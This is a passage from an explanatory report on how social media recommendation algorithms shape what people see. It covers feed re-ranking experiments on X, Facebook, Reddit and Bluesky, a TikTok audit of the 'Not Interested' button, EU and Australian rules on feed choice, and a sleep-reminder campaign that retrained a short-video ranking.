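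- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue. The researchers call this moreishness.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.

The average length of a visit, in items, and its average value to the reflective self are:

Length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

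Value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In the first formula, the first term is the number of items the reflective self wants, and the second is the number of extra items the user consumes after that. Each wanted item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and each extra item wastes time worth *W*. If a visit would have negative value, the reflective self does not open the app.

Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, so each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.5 and each extra item a loss of 1. The company tries three changes to its feed.

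| Feed | *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Extra items | Length of visit | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0.500 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0.500 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting | 0.900 | 0.800 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.900 | 0.857 | 10 | 6 | No visit | 0 |

The first two changes both lengthen the average visit from 11 items to 14. One raises the value to the user from 4 to 5.5, and the other lowers it to 1. A company that measured only the length of visits would see the same improvement from both. With the third change, a visit would last 16 items but have a value of −1, so the user would quit. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

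The company in this model tries to make its users happy, but it goes wrong by assuming that people who stay longer are better off. That assumption works well when no items are very moreish and all have roughly the same value. It can fail even for users without an impulsive self if the content takes longer to deliver less value, as when a company replaces one short instructional video with a long series.

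Tempting items can be the most valuable ones, so the model also does not imply that a feed should be as untempting as possible. The researchers suggest surveying people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the feed is probably both highly valuable and very moreish.

This theory has no data behind it and assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. It also fits the reply loop imperfectly. Writing a rebuttal takes more effort than tapping a heart, and a person might be glad to have written it. The mistake would then be treating the rebuttal as a request for more posts like the one it answered.

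A user who knows how the system learns could try to correct it by ignoring tempting posts, but would have to give up the immediate enjoyment of them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive self decides for how long. In that model, the user can align the algorithm with their interests only if they give enough weight to future rewards.

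### Reasons to trust behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers, because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and their answers may not predict what they do. Someone who asks for more foreign news but watches football every evening may be describing who they would like to be.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the algorithm for this gap, though it is hard to know whether they were right. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people without one. The researchers then asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person, so that they would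 be less concerned about looking good. Participants chose more reliable news than an engagement-based feed offered, and were more satisfied with the result. But people may choose more virtuously for someone else than for themselves.

Stated preferences seem to be more than a pose, because following them can leave people feeling better off. An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Most of these outcomes are self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than a record of who came back.

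Stated values may also be a poor guide to what people want from a particular service. Someone who values caring most may use X to follow crime and politics, and may not want a feed full of posts about caring. A mismatch in Epstein and colleagues' study therefore does not prove that a user would reject the feed. Milli and colleagues asked people about the tweets directly, and they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

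That result is also some evidence that behaviour can reveal interests people have not expressed. In the algorithmic feeds, 43% of tweets came from accounts the reader did not follow, compared with 31% in the chronological feeds, yet people rated the algorithmic feeds slightly higher. Few people could list every subject that would interest them, and some would be embarrassed to name a subject they enjoy.

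On the other hand, people can be good at predicting whether they will like a specific item. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that users of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings of films they had not seen better than recommender systems did. But ratings are an unstable standard. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and that showing them a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it.

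The practical obstacle is that a service can record thousands of reactions from a person who would answer only a few survey questions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one way around this. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well a video matches their interests, and gets thousands of answers a day. These answers showed that only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules for detecting interests were correct. Meta used the answers to train a model of what viewers say interests them.

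Many platforms do something similar. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that ranking partly by predicted survey answers can make people more likely to keep using a service. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to ask users what they want. For nearly every item, however, the system would still rely on a prediction of what the user would say.

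## Outside researchers re-rank the feed

Milli and colleagues built a feed from people's stated preferences, but they only re-sorted about twenty tweets per person, and nobody used the resulting feed. To learn how a different ranking affects people, researchers have to let them use it for days or months. Platforms rarely let outsiders do this, so some researchers now re-rank the feeds themselves. They randomly choose which participants get the new ranking, and participants can still like, follow, skip or leave.

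### Re-ranking in the browser

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title, did this on X with a browser extension. It worked in three steps whenever a participant opened the For You feed on a computer:

1. The extension intercepted the posts X had sent and passed them to the researchers' server.
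2. A language model on the server picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile.
3. The server sent back a new order, and the extension displayed it. The first load took about three seconds longer than usual for everyone, including people whose feed did not change.

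The researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the election campaign, and ran two ten-day experiments in parallel. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half, who could still find them by scrolling far enough. In the other, with 529 people, the extension added extra hostile posts to the feeds of a random half. These posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the recipient's political views, so this experiment changed which posts were available as well as their order.

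Before the changes, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed. Moving them down the feed cut the number people saw by 91.2%, which means few participants scrolled far enough to reach them. Adding more hostile posts raised exposure by 23.1%.

### Feelings towards the other party

The main outcome was affective polarization, which the Meta experiment also measured. Researchers usually calculate it from a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

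Affective polarization = warmth towards own party − warmth towards the other party

Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 35 has a score of 40. Some researchers report only the warmth towards the other party. Others add questions, such as how comfortable people would be having friends from each party.

Studies use different versions of the measure, so comparing their results takes some care. Piccardi and colleagues reported only warmth towards the other party. The day after the experiment, warmth was 2.11 degrees higher among people who had seen fewer hostile posts than in their control group, and 2.48 degrees lower among people who had seen more. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from 0.17 to 4.79, so both effects could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimates.

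In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more of them. The researchers found no such difference in emotions after the experiment, which suggests that the effect faded quickly.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. The first two alternatives in the table only reorder the posts the platform had picked, while the others add or replace posts.

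| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization (s.d.) | Positive experiences (s.d.) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
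| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

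Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 s.d. on an index that combined the thermometer with the question about friends, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.48 degrees from an average of about 40, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues compare the change to undoing two and a half years of growth. The comparison is correct, but it sounds impressive mainly because yearly growth is small compared with the differences between people.

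Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees on X, but their figure is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party. About half of the fall in their index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. If the same was true of the thermometer, warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in the earlier experiment.

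The evidence for the pooled effect is moderate. The researchers registered this analysis in advance, and the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction. But the researchers measured ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would pass the 5% threshold by chance. They found no detectable change in well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. People also did not know more about current events, even when the extension added news to their feeds.

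### What people did and noticed

On X, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes, reposts or replies, but hostile posts may still affect engagement. People who saw more of them reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and the experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance. The ranking changed how people felt about millions of their fellow citizens, but few participants were in a position to object to it, because 74.2% said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

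In the larger experiment, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in the browser, so these are changes of roughly 7% to 11%. The overall figures seem to reflect mainly the two reordering rankings, since the figures for those two alone are almost identical. A simple average of the five estimates for X would be an increase of 0.13 minutes.

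The increase on X is surprising. If X's own ranking already kept people on the site as long as possible, any change should have reduced their time there. X may be aiming for something else, or its ranking may have room for improvement. A less hostile ranking does not have to reduce the time users spend on a site. But the effect depends on the design, since Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day.

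The researchers also asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, connected with others in a meaningful way, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, meaning that people reported worse experiences. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to the feed. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization but also the largest fall in reported experience. If users had voted on the rankings according to how pleasant they were, they might have rejected Add News, even though it did the most to reduce their hostility.

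### Building a whole feed on Bluesky

An extension can only rearrange or add to a feed that a platform has already ranked. Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, lets outsiders build complete feeds for its users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) used this feature to compare three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans already on Bluesky, of whom 1,834 used the feeds and 1,475 completed the study.

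The first feed showed the newest posts first. The second ranked posts by predicted engagement, choosing popular posts that resembled those the person had engaged with before. The third, called "diversified extremity", also ranked by predicted engagement, but moved political posts up if they were constructive and down if they were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day.

Such an adjustment can be small. A trial version of the third feed multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by 1.02 if the post was purely constructive and by 0.965 if it was purely toxic. A purely constructive post with 1,000 likes would therefore rank above a purely toxic one with up to about 1,480. In a simulation, this reduced the toxic share of the top 250 posts from 4.3% to 2.8%.

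According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. In the paper's peer review file, a referee objected that such results mostly confirm that the algorithms worked as intended.

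The diversified feed, however, contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, even though its formula rewarded them. Brady and colleagues traced this partly to the penalty on frequent posters, who wrote more toxic posts and more constructive posts than other people.

Compared with people who had the chronological feed, people with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. Yet before the election, their estimate of how common toxic political posts were on Bluesky was 3.75 percentage points lower. People may therefore be poor judges of how a ranking has changed what they see.

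The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. But the study could not properly test whether a feed would drive people away, because participants had to log in twice a day and interact with posts at least three times a week.

The study is also weak evidence about affective polarization. Referees warned that the sample was too small to detect the likely effect on people's own animosity, and the researchers made that measure a secondary outcome. One referee, summarizing a later draft, wrote that the chronological feed reduced animosity.

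### Why the true effects may be larger or smaller

The effects on feelings are probably real, since two teams found them with different rankings, but they are small. By comparison, a review cited by Stray and colleagues found that attempts to reduce polarization shifted the feeling thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of those attempts were one-off exercises whose effects may not last, whereas a platform can apply a ranking to everyone indefinitely.

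The browser experiments may understate a ranking's effects because they did not change feeds on phones. Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the average was 40% and the effect grows in proportion to the share of the feed that changes, re-ranking everything would reduce polarization by about 0.07 s.d. (0.027 ÷ 0.4), which is still small. Participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, and people who write posts had no reason to adapt to a ranking that so few readers used.

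Other features of the experiments could make the effects look larger than they would be for most users. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and under 4% entered the sample. People willing to install software that reads their feeds may differ from other users. On X, Piccardi and colleagues excluded the 26.5% of otherwise eligible people whose feeds were less than 5% political. These people would have seen few hostile posts to begin with. Both experiments also took place around a bitter election, when feelings about the parties may have been unusually easy to change.

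The thermometer is another weakness because it relies on people to report their own feelings. Participants who guessed the purpose of a study might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although most people in the X experiment noticed nothing. In the longer experiment, only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the new rankings, which makes serious bias less likely. Participants also took the final survey while the new rankings were still running, so it does not show whether the change in feelings would outlast them.

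## User controls: rejecting items and choosing the ranking

Researchers chose the new order in the re-ranking experiments, but users can also deliberately change their own feeds. They can reject individual items, which is the simplest act of selection-based oversight, and leave the system to infer what they want. They can also choose a different ranking for the whole feed, which gives them some control over how the system makes its proposals, although there are usually only two options.

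### Rejecting videos on TikTok

New TikTok users can watch the For You feed without following any accounts. The feed starts from implicit signals, mainly how long they watch each video. Unfollowing the people who post about a subject may not remove it, because the feed may never have relied on those follows. A user who is tired of the subject can skip the videos, which is another implicit signal, or press "Not Interested", which is an explicit one.

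In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to compare the two. They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages in which the app reported what an account had watched. They then replayed those messages from new accounts to make copies with the same history. To check the copies, they looked at the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for an original account, four copies and three fresh accounts. The copies had about as many cooking videos queued as the original, and far more than the fresh accounts.

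The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, an account searched for the subject and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. The feed adapted quickly. Cooking and betting each made up 44.5% of the 200 videos shown to their respective accounts, and fitness made up 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for fitness and betting.

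The researchers then made six copies of a cooking account and used them to respond to cooking videos in three different ways. Each figure in the table covers 400 videos, 200 from each of two accounts.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share by about half, and the button cut it by 84%, to a level the researchers could not distinguish from that of an account with no history. This took few presses, since the two accounts that used the button saw only 19 cooking videos between them.

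The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each topic. The accounts that used the button watched each video on the topic before pressing it, which normally counts as a sign of interest. They still ended up with significantly fewer such videos than the skipping accounts in ten of the fifteen runs (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting). In the other five, skipping worked about as well. TikTok's system therefore seems to give pressing the button more weight than the viewing time before it.

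Many TikTok users say the button does nothing, but Kaplan and her colleagues think this result and those complaints can both be accurate. The automated accounts rejected every video on the topic that their software recognized, for 200 videos in a row, and few people are that persistent. People also have to find the button, which appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video. Even with a large statistical effect, 4.75% of videos, or about one in 21, are still about cooking, and that rate would be too high for someone with a painful reason to avoid a subject.

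There is also reason to expect better results for real users, because the accounts never took up a new interest. A person who rejects cooking videos will usually watch something else, which gives the system another subject to recommend instead.

### When a rejected topic comes back

Each of the fifteen runs had two account copies that skipped the topic and two that pressed the button. After 200 videos, one copy from each pair went back to watching everything on the topic while its twin kept rejecting it. The researchers recorded a "relapse" if the copy that went back got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin over the next 200 videos.

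| Topic | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

These counts show how often a difference passed a statistical threshold, but they are a poor measure of how much of the topic came back. If the twin saw 10 betting videos out of 200, the other account had to see at least 25 to count as a relapse, and 24 would have counted as no return. With only fifteen runs, a gap as wide as 11 to 5 would arise by chance roughly one time in fifteen even if both kinds of rejection were equally lasting.

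The return of a rejected topic isn't obviously a failure. Someone might reject cooking videos in January because of a diet and watch every one they see in March. A feed that still hid cooking would be putting an old choice ahead of the user's latest one. The accounts in the audit watched to the end every video they recognized as being on the topic. None of them stopped rejecting a topic and then showed no interest in it, so the audit is not evidence that topics return without renewed interest.

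The same behaviour by the system is a serious fault for someone trying to stop gambling. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model, the reflective self presses the button and the impulsive self watches the clip a week later. The system receives both signals but cannot distinguish which self sent each one. If it gives more weight to recent behaviour, it follows the impulsive self whenever that self acts last.

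The rate of return may be lower after "Not Interested" because the button had already removed most of the videos an account could go back to watching, rather than because TikTok remembers an explicit rejection for longer. Kaplan and colleagues limited the rejection phase to 200 videos partly so that some would be left. The betting results fit this explanation, since betting videos are rare in an ordinary feed. The fitness results fit it less well, because fitness videos were just as rare in the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, yet they came back in four of five runs after skipping.

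A control can avoid the problem by working as a rule that later clicks do not override, as muted words do on X. TikTok also has keyword filters, although the audit did not test them. Rules suit people who want to bind themselves, but they are imprecise. A filter on "bet" would miss betting videos that use a code word, and would hide a video captioned "bet you can't cook this".

Another remedy is to let people review a list of the feedback they have given. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, compares short-video services partly by whether users can amend or withdraw feedback. With such a list, the person who gave up the diet could remove "cooking" from it, and the person avoiding betting could see that the rejection was still there. A service could also ask users who start watching a rejected topic whether they have changed their minds.

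### A feed without profiling

The service still controls the ranking when users reject items. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations without profiling, the use of data about a person to predict what they will respond to.

Meta had such an option on Facebook and Instagram, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took the company to court over how it worked. Fabbri lists the group's three complaints. Users had trouble finding the option. The apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them, or even moved between the home page and the short-video section. And users could not make their choice permanent.

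Because Instagram switched back to Meta's ranking each time it was opened, someone who opened it ten times a day would have had to select the other feed about 300 times a month to keep it, while someone content with Meta's ranking had to do nothing. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes the result as "choice fatigue".

On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken the law. The court ordered the company to preserve a user's choice of feed when they reopen the app or website or go to another part of it (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Dutch users have had a lasting option since 1 January 2026, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. The alternative feed is chronological.

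An appeals court upheld the ruling on 10 March 2026. The decision has limited value as a precedent because, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing and contested only procedural points. The original case was also a summary proceeding, which is a fast way to obtain preliminary relief. Meta complied but said it would challenge the ruling further, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). The orders cover only users in the Netherlands.

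Even if users permanently switch off the algorithm, they still follow the accounts it led them to follow, as in the experiment on X. To undo that influence, they would also have to go through the list of accounts they follow.

The DSA also requires platforms to explain their recommendations, so that people know what they are choosing between. But Fabbri found that the page where Facebook was supposed to list the main factors behind its notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

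### Australia's prompt

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Most of the Act concerns protection from serious harm, but it also provides for a scheme called "My Feed, My Way", which asks every user to choose how their feed is ranked.

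Under the plan in the Australian Prime Minister's media release *My feed, My Way*, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. One option includes personalized recommendations, and the other is limited to the friends and creators the user follows. This is weaker than the switch to chronological feeds by default that some coverage described. The minister for communications said platforms would have to respect the user's choice, which was the issue in the Dutch case.

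GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but leaves open how the service orders them. The feed need not be chronological, and a platform might still rank friends' posts by predicted engagement.

Much will depend on people who close the notification without reading it. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, called the notification an opt-out pop-up and reported that most experts would have preferred to make the algorithm opt-in, so that only people who asked for it would get it. The government has yet to write the detailed rules, and the wider law has a 12-month transition period.

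An example shows why the experts cared about the default. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans surveyed preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Suppose all users had these preferences, but only half of those with a preference acted on it, and everyone else kept the default.

| Default feed | Users who end up with the chronological feed | Users who end up with the algorithmic feed |
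|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 23% | 77% |
| Chronological | 87% | 13% |

We made up the share of people who act, but changing it would not change the direction of the result. When many people never touch a setting, whoever picks the default largely determines the outcome. On X in 2023, 76% of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the default feed. That figure doesn't mean that 76% supported the algorithm, and we can't tell how many of them would have switched if asked.

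### Who prefers which feed

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said users claim to want a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. The Meta experiment during the 2020 election confirms that users engage less. Answers to surveys like YouGov's may still be accurate, because some people may want a chronological feed in order to spend less time on the app.

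A company that measures engagement also, in effect, gives more weight to people who spend more time on the feed, whereas a survey counts everyone equally. YouGov found that the heaviest users preferred the algorithm to the chronological feed by 44% to 38%, the reverse of the overall result.

Suppose a fifth of users are heavy users who spend three hours a day on social media and the rest spend 20 minutes. To match YouGov's overall figures, 48% of the lighter users would have to prefer the chronological feed and 21.5% the algorithm. The chronological feed would then lead by 20 percentage points if each person counted equally, but by only 4 (41% to 37%) if people were weighted by the minutes they spend. A company could therefore see much less demand for a chronological feed than a pollster does, even if everyone answered the poll sincerely.

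The heavy users may prefer the algorithm's ranking because people who like what it shows them stay longer, or because long use has made them accustomed to it. Light users may also have less experience of what they are rejecting.

People's opinions of "the algorithm" in general can differ from their opinions of the posts it selects. Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study judged individual tweets and, overall, slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Someone could sincerely tell a pollster that they want a chronological feed, then find it full of posts that bore them. A right to switch lets such a person try both, which is a better basis for a decision than a survey or the company's engagement figures, but only if they can tell which feed serves them better.

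### Paying for a better algorithm

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell which recommendation algorithm is better for them in a setting where the right answer is known. In July 2024, 296 Americans took part online, and the analysis covers 284 of them. They chose among lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef used lotteries because a single question about risk was enough to estimate each lottery's value to each person, which can't be done as exactly for items in a real feed.

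In every round, an algorithm selected ten lotteries out of twenty and put them in order. One algorithm ranked them purely by their value to the participant. The other also served an imaginary platform that had to pay the winnings:

Platform's score = value to the participant − expected cost to the platform

Both terms range from 0 to 1. For a cautious person who would accept $2.50 for certain instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing, Schleef's formulas give the following scores for two lotteries.

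| Lottery | Value to the participant | Cost to the platform | Platform's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $10 or $5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $5 for certain | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The first lottery never pays less than the second and often pays more, so the aligned algorithm ranks it first. The platform's algorithm ranks the certain $5 first because it pleases a cautious person at little cost. Like an engagement-ranked feed, its list is personalized and even appealing, but it also serves someone else's goal.

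Participants spent ten rounds with each algorithm. The screen always showed whether they were using "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2", but nobody told them how either one worked. They chose the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the aligned algorithm and 21.3% of the time with the platform's, and they went about two places further down the platform's list, so they did not follow the order blindly. The lotteries they chose with the platform's algorithm were still worth an average of $0.70 less in expected winnings.

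Each person then received $1 and could spend it to influence which algorithm they got for the last ten rounds. A 50–50 draw was free, and each percentage point away from it cost two cents. On average, people paid $0.14 towards the aligned algorithm, which raised its chances from 50% to 57%. The amount a person paid had little to do with how much they had gained from the aligned algorithm.

In an earlier version of the paper, Schleef reported that each additional $1 of estimated gain raised willingness to pay by only $0.15, and concluded that people underestimated the better algorithm. The July 2026 revision omits that figure. In it, Schleef concludes that people formed a rough impression of the two algorithms and did not reliably price the difference between them.

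The revision also shows that the price was too high. Paying $1 raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by only 50 percentage points, so it made financial sense only if that algorithm was worth more than $2. Schleef calculated that it was worth less than that to everyone. Only one of the last ten rounds could count towards the bonus, so the seven points that people bought for $0.14 added about $0.05 to their expected winnings.

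This makes the weak link between payment and gain harder to interpret. Participants who understood both algorithms perfectly would have paid nothing, whether their gain was large or small, so they would show no link at all. Schleef allows that some may have paid to save effort, but people took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm. A fairer test would set a price at which the better algorithm was worth buying for only some participants, and check whether they were the ones who bought it.

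Even so, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a menu of algorithms would protect users by itself. Participants compared two labelled lists in quick succession, and the options differed only in their odds. People choosing between real feeds have to compare thousands of unlike posts seen on different days, and they get no payout at the end by which to judge their choice.

### Results a user can check

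Earlier experiments support the same conclusion, since most people did not notice when researchers re-ranked their feeds on X or hid Google's AI summaries. Many people therefore can't tell from experience which ranking is better for them when a control offers the choice.

Other controls are easy for users to check. For the Australian scheme, GeekRadar suggests choosing the feed of followed accounts on Friday and seeing whether it is still there on Saturday. Users can also see whether a post containing a muted word appears, or whether a stranger shows up in a feed that should contain only friends. When such a control fails, the user knows what to complain about. For much the same reason, the Dutch court could rule on the reverting feed without deciding whether Meta's ranking was good or bad for anyone.

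"Not Interested" is harder to judge. A drop from 61 cooking videos in 200 to about 10 is easy to notice. But a drop from six fitness videos in 200 to three could easily be luck, and few people would notice it. The service could report how many videos on a rejected topic it showed before and after the rejection.

Numbers can also make a choice of ranking more concrete. Fabbri helped build an experimental short-video site where users set their interest in each topic with sliders and type in how many videos they want from each of two algorithms. If the site labels each video with its algorithm, a user who asks for five from one algorithm can count whether five arrive. The user must still judge whether those five were worth watching, but that is a much smaller question than whether an entire feed serves their interests.

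## A sleep-reminder campaign: how choices retrain the ranking

Rankings learn mostly from what people watch and skip, and only occasionally from a button such as "Not Interested". *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines how a small amount of this behavioral data may change a feed. When a video platform urged people to go to bed, they stayed up longer, possibly because the ranking learned from how they responded.

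### One extra video

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, recorded short videos reminding viewers that it was late. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. It added a fixed bonus to the reminders' usual scores for these users between 1 and 5 a.m.

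The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and ended for each user once a reminder had appeared. The campaign therefore added at most one boosted video to a feed of about 400 videos a day. The other 90% of users kept the usual ranking and sometimes saw a reminder anyway.

Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all of them active on the first day. Reminders reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. The table shows how the campaign changed the time people spent that week.

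| Time spent | Whole treatment group | People who saw a reminder because of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| On the app, 1–5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| On the app, all day | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Watching short videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Watching live streams | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The last column is roughly the difference between the groups divided by 0.162, the difference in the share of people who saw a reminder. It implies that one video, usually under 30 seconds long, nearly doubled these people's night-time use, a surprisingly large effect.

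The increase also outlasted the campaign. Night-time use in the treatment group was 6.9% higher in the following week and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, although some of those weekly estimates were significant only at the 10% level.

The reminders may have worked as intended for users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among these users, night-time use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but this difference was also significant only at the 10% level.

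### A mistake that clicks never reveal

Luo and colleagues think the ranking had underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos, and had shown them too few for the estimate to be corrected. An invented example with two topics shows how a feedback loop can preserve such a mistake.

A ranking estimates that a user will click on 50% of news videos and 40% of music videos. The estimate for news is correct, but the user would click on 60% of music videos. Because the ranking always shows the topic with the higher estimate, the user sees only news until the company temporarily boosts music.

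| Stage | Estimate for news | Estimate for music | What the user sees | Clicks per 100 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boost | 0.5 | 0.4 | Only news | 50 |
| During the boost | 0.5 | 0.4, then about 0.6 | 100 music videos | About 60 |
| After the boost | 0.5 | About 0.6 | Only music | About 60 |

Before the boost, the user clicks on half the news videos, just as the ranking predicted. More data makes the estimate for news more certain but adds no information about music. The ranking could therefore correctly predict every response it records and still be showing the wrong topic. The user chooses freely throughout, but only among the videos shown.

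Users' choices correct overestimates quickly, but underestimates can last indefinitely. If the ranking had estimated 0.7 for music, it would have shown music videos, recorded about 60 clicks per 100 videos and lowered the estimate.

A boost also has to produce enough data to change the ranking. The table assumes that the new data replaces the old estimate, but a real system might combine the two. If it gave the old estimate as much weight as 50 observations, the estimate after 20 music videos and 12 clicks would be (20 + 12)/(50 + 20), or 0.46, and the feed would go back to showing only news. After 100 videos and 60 clicks, it would be (20 + 60)/(50 + 100), or 0.53, and music would rank above news. Luo and colleagues' model has a similar threshold because updating a ranking is costly. They use the term "inaction zone" for the range of evidence too weak to trigger an update.

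The user could also correct the mistake by searching for music and watching the results, but only if they already know what they are missing.

### Had the ranking learned?

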